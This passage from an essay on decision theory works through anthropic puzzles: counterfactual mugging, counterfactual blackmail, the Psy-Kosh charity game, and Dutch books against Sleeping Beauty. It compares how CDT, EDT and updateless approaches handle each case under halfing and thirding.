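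How much the simulation cares about the original matters just as much. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 online post, notes that EDT with halfing is sure to agree with the best ex ante policy only under certain conditions, one of which is that the agent cares about the payoffs of others in exactly her situation as much as about her own. If the simulated homeowner does not care about the original at all, a halfer counts only the losses in cases where she is real. Her expected loss is then $5,000 if she refuses and $495 if she pays, so she pays. She refuses only if, as the simulation, she would care at least 82% as much about the original's money as the original does, whereas in Newcomb's problem one part in a thousand was enough.

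A causal decision theorist doesn't need any of this to refuse the termite letter. If the homeowner is real, paying wastes $1,000, and if she is the simulation, paying can cause the owner of a sound house to receive a pointless demand. CDT therefore recommends refusing under either rule, whatever she expects herself to do.

### A demand with a threat behind it

The predictor in the termite case never harms anyone who refuses. In Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail, the harm is real and it is the CDT agent who pays. A researcher has built a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both the researcher and a trading agent at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending $100 million. The cautious researcher releases it only after predicting that the agent will pay.

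If the agent is sure that the virus is real, it should pay under CDT, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher predicts this and so releases the virus. An agent that would have refused would never have faced the choice. The agent should also pay under EDT, since refusing is no longer evidence of anything that could make up for the crash.

Treutlein's point can help a causal decision theorist with this demand. Suppose that the researcher predicts by simulating the agent with the virus already released, and that the simulation cares about the original's money. An agent that expects to pay has credence 1/2 in being the simulation. As the simulation, it would save the original $100 million by refusing, because the researcher would then keep the virus back. As the original, it would lose an extra $50 million. The expected gain from refusing is

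½ × $100 million − ½ × $50 million = $25 million

An agent that expects to refuse should conclude that it is the simulation, since nobody releases the virus against an agent that refuses, and it has no reason to change its mind. So refusing is ratifiable and paying is not. But if the virus were more destructive, and the crash would cost more than $200 million, an agent that expects to pay would also have good reason to do so, and both policies would be ratifiable, as in Bomb.

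### Counterfactual mugging

In the blackmail cases, the best policy is to refuse to pay, but Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a demand where the best policy, judged in advance, is to pay. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and is asking you for $100 because the coin landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You did not know about the arrangement beforehand, and you will never meet Omega again.

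Ex ante, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But you know that the coin landed tails, so paying gets you nothing and costs you $100. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that both CDT and EDT refuse. It contrasts them with updateless decision theory, which chooses the policy that was best before the agent learned anything and therefore pays.

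Unlike the termite letter, this case gives EDT no reason to pay. Your answer would be evidence about what Omega would have done on heads, but you already know the coin didn't land heads. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have bound yourself to pay, and Nesov suggests a contract under which you would lose $1,000 for refusing. He rules this out by having Omega explain the game only after the toss. He also rules out repeated play, where paying today might earn you $10,000 another day, which could give even a causal decision theorist a reason to pay.

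Someone who accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics might pay to benefit a version of herself in another branch, where the coin landed heads and Omega hands out the $10,000. In a postscript, Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin lands tails in practically every branch, so that almost no version of her collects anything.

Readers of the post looked for everyday parallels. One imagined a lottery company selling the last two of its $100 tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Another reader thought that you owe Bob the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you have other reasons to repay Bob: he is a friend, you might want him to do the same again, and he spent $100 on your behalf, while Omega spent nothing.

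The best ex ante policy also depends on which predictors you might have met. One reader invented No-mega, who never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the chance of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the chance of meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so refusing is better if p is above about 33%. Others answered that Nesov's problem gives you good reason to believe in Omega and none to believe in No-mega. This is fair if you set your policy after hearing of Omega. If you judge policies from before you had heard of either predictor, you have to estimate how likely each one seemed at that point, and it is not obvious what those estimates should be.

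### When you can doubt that the coin landed tails

Heighn argues in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* that you do not know how the coin landed. If it landed heads, Omega has to find out what you would have done on tails, and might do so by simulating you and having a simulated Omega tell you that the coin landed tails. You might be in that simulation now. Heighn compares this to waking in one of two identical white rooms after a coin toss, with a box in front of you that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, and it would make no sense to ask what you should do "given that it landed tails", because you cannot tell how it landed.

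Whatever your policy is, there is one real reader on tails and one simulated reader on heads, so halfers and thirders both give credence 1/2 to being the simulation. If you care about the original's money, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under both CDT and EDT, the same as the ex ante figure. The two rules disagreed about the termite letter because the number of readers there depended on the homeowner's policy.

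The credence of 1/2 is justified if Omega simulates you once when the coin lands heads and never when it lands tails, and if the simulation is conscious and sees everything that you see. Paying does not require a credence that high. If your credence in being the simulation is c, paying is better when

$10,000 × c > $100 × (1 − c)

or when c is above 1/101. A 1% chance that Omega simulates you on heads is enough to reach that threshold.

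If Omega runs the simulation before it tosses the coin, there is a simulated reader on tails as well. A thirder then has credence 1/3 in each of three positions, and a halfer has 1/2 in being the simulation on heads and 1/4 in each position on tails. Thirders and halfers all still pay with Nesov's prizes, but they can choose differently when the prize is smaller. If the prize were $150, paying would still be the better policy when judged before the toss, by $25 on average. A thirder who follows EDT would refuse, because she would expect to gain a third of $150 and lose two-thirds of $100.

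As in Bomb, you would know you were real if Omega simulated you in a different scene, such as one where it described the game and asked what you would do. You would also know it if you were certain that simulations are not conscious.

Omega's honesty is another difficulty for Heighn. If the coin lands heads, the simulated Omega falsely tells a conscious being that it landed tails. If Omega is honest with everyone, including people it simulates, then the coin did land tails and you are real. Heighn therefore has to read the promise of honesty as covering only what the real Omega says to real people. That reading is possible but strained for Nesov's version, where he states outright that the coin landed tails and that Omega "won't even consider" giving you the $10,000. Someone who pays because the coin may have landed heads is solving a different problem, though perhaps a more realistic one,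 since a real person would have only Omega's word for the toss.

### Predictors who simulate nobody

Changing how the predictor works can remove these doubts. Suppose, as one of Heighn's readers did for Bomb, that she studies your brain and deduces your answer without running anything that could have experiences. She is just as accurate, and the ex ante figures for both problems stay the same, but everyone who reads a demand is now real.

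| | Best policy ex ante | EDT with halfing, one simulated reader | EDT with halfing, no simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termite letter | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

Thirding gives the same answers in the last column, because every world that still fits the evidence contains exactly one reader. If there is no simulation, CDT refuses both demands, so it does better than EDT on the termite letter but no better on the mugging. FDT refuses the letter and pays Omega with either kind of predictor, for the same reason it takes Left in both versions of Bomb.

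As with Newcomb's problem, a predictor who knows people's opinions may not need to simulate them. For example, some of Nesov's readers said at once that they would pay, and another said his gut told him "Hell no!" A predictor who knows only that someone strictly follows EDT and is sure she is real could foresee that she will pay when she gets the termite letter. The researcher in the original case can read the agent's source code, and might prove what the agent will do without running it.

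Under Cooper and colleagues' general rule, a causal decision theorist could justify paying Omega even if there is no simulation. She would give some weight to "being" the prediction Omega makes if the coin lands heads, as Dorothea gave weight to being her sister. With suitable weights, paying becomes ratifiable. But Dorothea's sister was a person in a similar predicament. An analysis of someone's brain does not hear Omega's request, so a person who has just heard it has no reason to believe she is such an analysis.

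## Whether to act on the updated belief at all

Someone who pays Omega acts on the odds before the toss, even though what she knows now favors refusing. The same conflict can arise among ordinary people, without a predictor or a simulation. A LessWrong commenter called Psy-Kosh found the standard example, which Yudkowsky discussed in 2009.

An organiser gathers ten people who all want a certain charity to get as much money as possible. He tosses a fair coin and then picks "deciders" at random, one if it lands heads and nine if it lands tails. He asks each decider privately to say yes or no. If they say yes, he gives the charity $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails. If they say no, he gives it $700 either way.

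Before the toss, a policy of saying yes is worth ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550, so the ten agree to say no. The organiser then tells one of them, Carol, that she is a decider. Her chance of being picked was 1/10 on heads and 9/10 on tails, so she should now be 90% confident of tails. Saying yes seems to be worth

0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910

which is more than $700. Every decider would reach this figure however the coin landed, and all ten could have foreseen it when they made their agreement.

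Psy-Kosh's original version appears in the comment thread *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* Twenty people each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, and those who draw green have to decide. Yudkowsky had posed a similar puzzle about twenty copies of one person in green and red rooms, and Psy-Kosh wanted to show that the puzzle did not need copies. If the ten people were copies of one another, a halfer could say that someone in Carol's situation was bound to exist, so her credence in tails should stay at 1/2. But Carol has her own name and memories and might not have been picked, so halfers and thirders agree that her credence in tails should be 90%.

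One commenter replied that somebody was certain to draw a green marble whichever bucket was used, so a plan for the whole group should use the original 50%. Psy-Kosh thought anyone holding a green marble should update, but might still have to choose as if she hadn't because of the payout rules.

The mistake in the $910 calculation is easier to see if we count only the difference "yes" makes. The charity gains $300 on tails and loses $600 on heads.

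Before the toss: ½ × $300 − ½ × $600 = −$150

Carol's calculation: 0.9 × $300 − 0.1 × $600 = +$210

Carol's odds favour tails by nine to one because there are nine deciders on tails and one on heads. She then credits her own answer with the whole $300, although it takes nine people's answers to produce it. The other eight do the same, so together they count the $300 nine times. If Carol counted only a ninth of it, saying yes would be worth 0.9 × $300/9 − 0.1 × $600 = −$30. There are five deciders on average, so the expected total is 5 × −$30 = −$150, which matches the value calculated before the toss.

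Carol can therefore say no without giving up her 90% credence. CDT also supports saying no if she expects the others to keep to the agreement. Suppose the organiser donates nothing when the deciders disagree. If Carol expects the others to say no, saying no is worth $700 and saying yes only $10, since a lone yes counts only if she is the sole decider. If she expects them all to say yes, saying yes is worth $910 and saying no $70. Both policies, including the better one, are therefore ratifiable, as often happens with causal thirders. Carol runs into trouble only if she treats her answer as evidence about everyone else's and counts the full result as her own.

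### Betting against Sleeping Beauty

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one at a time but that together guarantee her a loss. Several philosophers have tried to use Dutch books to settle whether Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3.

Christopher Hitchcock published the best-known one in 2004. On Sunday, a bookie sells Beauty a bet for $15 that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a bet for $10 that pays $20 if it landed heads. Her net winnings are:

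| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday | +$10 | −$10 |
| Tuesday | no bet | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet looks fair to someone whose credence in heads is always 1/2, and the bookie can add a few cents to make her want it.

A Dutch book proves nothing if it relies on hiding something from the victim. Suppose a bookie sells Beauty, a thirder, an even $15 bet on heads on Sunday, and on Monday gets her to stake $20 to win $10 on tails. She loses $5 either way, but only if he stays away on Tuesday. If he offered the second bet again that day, she would make $5 overall on tails. If she knows he comes only on Mondays, she can infer from his arrival that it is Monday, so her credence in tails falls to 1/2 and she turns him down. Hitchcock's bookie avoids this problem by taking the same drug as Beauty and sleeping and waking on the same schedule, so he never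 knows more than she does. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argues that the bookie's knowledge is irrelevant, since he could mislead her by accident, and that it matters only that she would still accept the bets if she fully understood the terms.

Hitchcock's bets exploit halfers who follow CDT, but not those who follow EDT. A halfer who follows CDT values the waking bet at ½ × $10 − ½ × $10 = $0, so she will accept it for a few extra cents. A halfer who follows EDT reasons that if the coin landed tails, she makes the same bet on both days and loses $20. She values the bet at ½ × $10 − ½ × $20 = −$5 and refuses.

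Briggs found a second Dutch book that catches thirders who follow EDT. On Sunday, Beauty wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking she is offered a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. If she takes everything, she again loses $5 whatever happens. The waking bets in the two books are worth:

| | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with halfing | $0 | −$7.50 |
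| EDT with halfing | −$5 | −$5 |
| CDT with thirding | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| EDT with thirding | −$10 | $0 |

The two combinations with a zero are the ones that a small sweetener can exploit. The other two refuse both bets, and Briggs proves that no Dutch book of this kind can catch them. Let P(W) be the prior probability of a world W, n(W) the number of wakings in it, and x(W) what one bet pays there. A causal thirder gives W a credence proportional to P(W) × n(W) and counts the bet once. An evidential halfer gives W a credence of P(W) and counts the bet n(W) times. Both therefore accept a bet when

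Σ P(W) × n(W) × x(W) > 0

A causal halfer leaves out n(W), and an evidential thirder includes it twice. The termite letter fits this pattern, since the evidential halfer refused to pay and the evidential thirder paid when the case included a simulation.

To show that this test is safe, Briggs imagines a second agent who bets only once in each world, with stakes multiplied by the expected number of wakings. Paul Teller had already proved that such an agent cannot fall for a Dutch book if she updates by Conditionalization. For every way the bets can turn out, Beauty does at least as well as the second agent in some world with that outcome. So if Beauty were guaranteed to lose, the second agent would be too, which Teller ruled out.

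The proof assumes that Beauty is certain she will bet the same way at every waking she cannot tell apart from this one. It also assumes that accepting a bet gives no evidence about the coin and has no effects besides the payout. Even with these assumptions, Hitchcock's argument counts against halfing only for people who accept CDT. Zhang, who defends halfing, argues that CDT is the wrong theory to use in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

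Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out that Lewis's kind of halfer is vulnerable to a sure loss under either decision theory, because her credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. For example, on Sunday she might bet $15 on tails at even odds and then, once the researchers have told her that it is Monday, risk $20 to win $10 on heads. She would lose $5 however the coin landed. She makes the second bet only once, so both decision theories value it the same way. Bostrom's kind of halfer would reject the second bet because her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

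Briggs also gives a reason to prefer thirding that does not depend on bets. Suppose the researchers show Beauty a red piece of paper at one waking and a blue piece at the other, in an order set by a second coin. If the first coin lands heads, she sees only the first piece. When she sees red, three of the four combinations of the two coins remain possible, and the usual halfing rule gives each a credence of 1/3. Only one of them includes heads, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Seeing blue would have the same effect. It seems wrong that a colour with no connection to the first coin should matter so much, and a thirder's credence is 1/3 with or without the paper. Some halfers have looked for a version of their rule that avoids this problem.

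### Rooms of different colours

Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, shows that details like the colour of the paper also make the combination of halfing and EDT fail. In his version, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday's waking. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

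On Sunday, a bookie sells her a bet for $20 that pays $42 if the second coin says grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a bet for $24 that pays $33 if the second coin says opposite. The four possible sequences are equally likely:

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
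| In the white room | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | no bet |
| In the black room | no bet | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1, so she takes it. Now suppose she wakes in a white room. This rules out the last sequence, and each of the others contains exactly one white waking, so halfers and thirders both give each a credence of 1/3. If she follows CDT, the new bet is worth (2/3) × $9 − (1/3) × $24 = −$2, and she refuses. If she follows EDT, she notices that nothing about the colours affects the bet, so accepting it in the white room is strong evidence that she also accepts it in the black one. Its value is then

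(2/3) × $18 − (1/3) × $24 = +$4

She accepts, and by the same reasoning she would accept in a black room.

Before the experiment, the expected value of always accepting this bet is ½ × $18 − ½ × $24 = −$3. This policy looks better from the white room because Beauty counts what she would win by betting in a black room but has ruled out the only sequence in which she would lose there. Halfing cannot cancel this mistake because it gives the same credences as thirding. Briggs's proof doesn't apply because it assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

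A follower of EDT could deny that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer answers that we can add details that make this denial unreasonable. For example, a brain scan might have shown Beauty that the colour of a room doesn't influence how she decides. The bets still work if she is only 99% sure that she would choose the same way in both rooms.

Carol is in the same position as Beauty in the white room. If the coin landed heads, any of the ten people might have been the sole decider, and a yes from that person would have cost the charity $600. Learning that she is a decider rules out nine of the ten heads cases for Carol but only one of the ten tails cases. If she treats her answer as a sign of what the others would say, she makes Beauty's mistake even if she is a halfer.

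Conitzer also constructs a version without amnesia, in which two women who think alike wake in separate rooms and bet from a joint account. He admits that a guaranteed loss for two people less clearly shows that either is irrational. He says the argument doesn't seem to apply when a choice is evidence about something in the environment, such as a brain lesion or a prediction. It therefore doesn't undermine EDT's reason for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, although Conitzer thinks anyone sympathetic to EDT should worry.

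### Whether a sure loss is irrational

Schwarz questioned the whole method in a 2008 post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. He describes a game in which two people each get a closed box. A coin toss has determined whether each box contains $60 or both are empty. If you open your box, you keep any money in it, but you pay $40 if it is empty. You also pay $40 if the other player opens hers and it is empty.

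Opening your box gives you an even chance of gaining $60 or losing $40, so it raises your expected payoff by $10 whatever the other player does. But if you both open, you each expect to lose $10, and if neither does, you each expect to lose nothing, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other player is your clone, you should leave the box closed according to EDT and open it according to CDT. Schwarz then adds a side bet that costs $65 and pays $140 if the boxes are empty. The bet is good by itself, but two clones who follow CDT will buy it, open their boxes, and lose exactly $5 each however the coin landed.

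Schwarz thinks the clones have done nothing wrong. Each controls only her own box, and given that the other is opening hers, leaving her own closed would raise her expected loss from $5 to $15. He then shows that a causal halfer faces the same payoffs, with the two days in place of the two players, if the bookie offers Beauty $60 on heads against $40 on tails at each waking, along with the side bet on Sunday. She can't decide for both wakings, so she should bet and accept the $5 loss.

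One reader objected that clones are separate people who may not care about each other, while Beauty bears every loss herself. Schwarz replied that this changes nothing if the payoffs are the same. He imagined a prisoner whose partner will get whatever sentence the prisoner gets. Even if the prisoner cares only about his partner, he should defect, because he still can't affect what the partner chooses.

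This is a good reply to anyone who treats a sure loss as proof of inconsistency, and it could equally defend an evidential thirder against Briggs's bets. But it explains the loss less well than the parallel with Newcomb's problem suggests. A two-boxer can say that the predictor punished her for being rational, but a causal thirder follows the same decision theory as Schwarz's Beauty, faces the same bookie, and avoids the loss. She values the waking bet at (1/3) × $60 − (2/3) × $40, or about −$6.67, so she refuses it, keeps the side bet, and makes $5 on average. The causal halfer's loss therefore depends on her credence as well as on CDT, and Schwarz needs a separate argument for that credence.

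### Choosing without the update

If bets cannot settle Beauty's credence, perhaps she can decide what to do without one. Armstrong (2017) proposes this in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. His theory uses the ordinary chance of heads, what Beauty wants, and the fact that her copies will choose as she does. She doesn't need to estimate how likely she is to be any particular copy.

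One reason he gives is that the usual tests of a probability stop working in these cases. A well-calibrated person who says "50%" should be right half the time, but in Sleeping Beauty this could mean half of her wakings or half of the experiments. Another is that Hitchcock's and Briggs's arguments rely on the unstated assumption that Beauty's selves pool their money. It isn't obvious that Monday's Beauty would give up a chocolate so that Tuesday's could have three. If she wouldn't, the "sure loss" is split between selves who don't pool their money, and none of them need regret her own bet.

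Armstrong therefore asks first whom each copy cares about. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Judged before the toss, the most that she should pay depends on her aims:

| What Beauty wants | Value of buying at price x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Money for a single cause, or the largest total for her copies | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x | 2/3 |
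| The highest average for her copies | ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x | 1/2 |

A causal thirder would pay the first price and a causal halfer the second. Armstrong's approach turns their disagreement about probability into a difference in aims.

It is harder to say what selfish agents should do. Armstrong distinguishes psychological from physical selfishness and says that they lead to different decisions. This could happen in a version of the experiment where one Beauty is created on heads and two on tails. If a selfish Beauty assumes that she would have been created either way, she should pay at most 1/2 for the ticket. If she thinks of herself as one of two possible people, one of whom never exists on heads, then on heads she has only a half chance of existing and losing her money. The ticket is then worth ½ × (1 − x) − ¼ × x, and she should pay up to 2/3. Defining selfishness therefore involves the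 old dispute about whether you could have failed to exist.

Armstrong's theory also covers agents who are not exact copies of each other. For these cases he uses "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that become true if the agents hold them. For example, if several agents openly promise to choose as though each were choosing for all of them, and they keep the promise, each is right to believe that the others will choose as she does. Armstrong claims only that agents benefit from following his theory, not that it is ideal.

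He applies it to the Presumptuous Philosopher, who was a trillion times more confident in the theory with more observers. Someone who cares about total welfare will bet like the philosopher, because a trillion times as many people win the bet if the larger universe is real, but someone who cares about average welfare will not. Neither has to claim to have discovered the size of the universe by reasoning alone, which is what seemed absurd in the story.

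Under the theory, Carol should say no, because all ten people share one cause and a policy of saying no brings it more on average. But Armstrong's reason for avoiding probabilities does not apply to her. Among the games in which Carol is a decider, the coin lands tails in nine out of ten. There is no other way to count these games, so she has a good credence and needs only a rule for using it.

Updateless decision theory, which implies that people should pay Omega, gives a more general rule. The agent finds the policy that is best given the prior probabilities of the possible worlds, then takes the action it prescribes for her situation. She uses her evidence to identify that situation, but never to update those probabilities. The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed a similar rule, in which the agent follows the strategy that maximises expected value under her initial credences, those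 she would have before any evidence.

On this view, Carol's problem and counterfactual mugging have the same structure. Both Carol and someone who pays Omega keep heads at 50% in their calculations, although the evidence has reduced it to 10% for Carol and to zero for the person who pays. Many people find Carol's reasoning much easier to accept, perhaps because she can also justify her answer from her updated beliefs, as the −$30 calculation shows. A person who is sure that she is real and that the coin landed tails cannot justify paying that way.

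### The case for updating anyway

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an evidential thirder can know all about Briggs's Dutch book and keep both her credence and her decision theory. If she can commit in advance on Sunday, she will commit to refusing the waking bets, because she can see then that taking every bet guarantees a loss. If she can't, she will take the bet she is offered when she wakes, because she then believes that tails is twice as likely as heads, and the bet is worth taking on that belief. She has no reason to ignore that belief just because she would have preferred a different plan on Sunday.

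This is consistent but has an odd result. On Sunday, taking the waking bets has an expected value of ½ × −$20 + ½ × $10 = −$5. She would therefore pay up to $5 to keep the bookie away, even though she knows she will be glad to see him each time she wakes.

The post mainly criticizes using a decision theory to choose one's beliefs. According to Briggs's pairing, followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT should be halfers. Someone persuaded to switch from CDT to EDT would therefore have to raise her credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2, although she had learned nothing about the coin. If she were undecided between the two theories, it is unclear what she should believe. The pairing also assumes that she cares about other people in her situation as much as about herself, so if that changed, she might have to change her beliefs again.

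Paul Christiano's calculator example, which the post discusses as an objection to updating, shows how much combining thirder updating with EDT can distort betting. You start out 50% confident in a mathematical statement, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time says it is true. Suppose that a vast number of your copies each check the same statement on their own calculator, and that you care equally about all their winnings. If the statement is true, 99 times as many copies see "true" as would if it were false, so as a thirder you are 99% confident. If you also follow EDT, you count 99 times as many winning bets if the statement is true as losing bets if it is false. You will then bet at odds of up to 9,801 to 1, when you should stop at 99 to 1.

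A halfer who follows EDT bets at exactly 99 to 1, but her credence in the statement is still 50%, because somebody was going to see "true" whatever the answer was. Even though she bets well, 50% is difficult to accept as a belief, since it means she has learned nothing from consulting a very reliable calculator. This is Bostrom's problem of freak observers again.

Halfing doesn't always protect a follower of EDT from bad bets either. In a case from the post, ten people have identical evidence apart from their jackets. One of them gets a red jacket if a coin lands heads, and all ten do if it lands tails. Anyone with a red jacket can accept a deal that pays her $5 on heads and costs her $1 on tails. If they all accept, the group loses $2.50 on average (½ × $5 − ½ × $10). A halfer who cares only about her own money sees an even chance of gaining $5 or losing $1, and accepts. An equally selfish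 thirder thinks tails is ten times as likely as heads, values the deal at about −$0.45, and refuses. If bad bets are a reason to reject an update rule, this case counts against halfing.

The post is least convincing when it treats the ex ante standpoint as one an agent no longer occupies. That may be right for someone who first hears about Omega's game after the toss. But Carol and her colleagues discussed their strategy before the toss, knew everything about the game, and chose to say no. They had already allowed for everything she has learned since.

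### How much ignorance to pretend

Carol actually occupied her earlier standpoint, so she knows where to judge her policy from. Someone who faces Omega without warning has to imagine one, and she could place it just before the toss, before she had heard of Omega, or before she knew anything. Placing it further back usually makes no difference, because a policy can include a response to each fact she might learn. It matters when the earlier standpoint includes possibilities that she has since ruled out and in which a different policy would have been rewarded, such as an encounter with No-mega.

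In the defence of updating, the author proposes that an agent who decides to stop updating should use the credences she has on the day she decides. A reader asked in the comments on the post why that day should be special. Suppose you resolve to be updateless, using your present beliefs. You might then think that if you had known about the idea at fifteen, you would have made the same resolution with the beliefs you had then. That you didn't looks like an accident of history, which you could correct now by acting as if you had. The author replied that failing to make the resolution at fifteen would have been a mistake only from the standpoint of that earlier self, whose perspective is no longer yours. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to be able to lock in their later choices.

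The author's answer avoids an endless regress into the past, but it makes the right choice depend on when you took up decision theory. If two people had the same evidence, but one had made her resolution yesterday and the other had never thought about it, the first would pay Omega and the second would keep her $100.

Judging policies from a point before an agent knew who she was can also change what she cares about. Suppose a coin toss gave one of two selfish twins $100 and the other nothing, and the twin with the money can press a button that takes it away and gives her sister $150. She has no selfish reason to press it. But before she knew which twin she would be, a policy of pressing had an expected value of $75 to her, and a policy of not pressing had an expected value of $50. If being updateless requires her to pretend that she doesn't know who she is, it also requires her to act as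 though she cared about her sister. Some people would welcome that, but they should defend it as an ethical claim, because it doesn't follow from the usefulness of commitments.

Mathematical facts cause a further problem. Psy-Kosh's marble game used a "logical coin", which replaces the toss with a mathematical question whose answer nobody present knows. Suppose Omega asks you for $100 because the millionth digit of pi is odd, and says it would have given you $10,000 if the digit had been even and it had predicted that you would pay. You can't work out the digit in your head, so it seems much like a coin, and an updateless agent might pay. Now suppose Omega uses the first digit after the decimal point. You have known since school that this digit is 1, so it is hard to take the $10,000 seriously. Yet before you learned the digit, a policy of paying was worth an expected $4,950. An agent who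 sets aside her knowledge of pi needs some reason not to set aside the rest of her arithmetic too, and without arithmetic she could not work out which policy was best.
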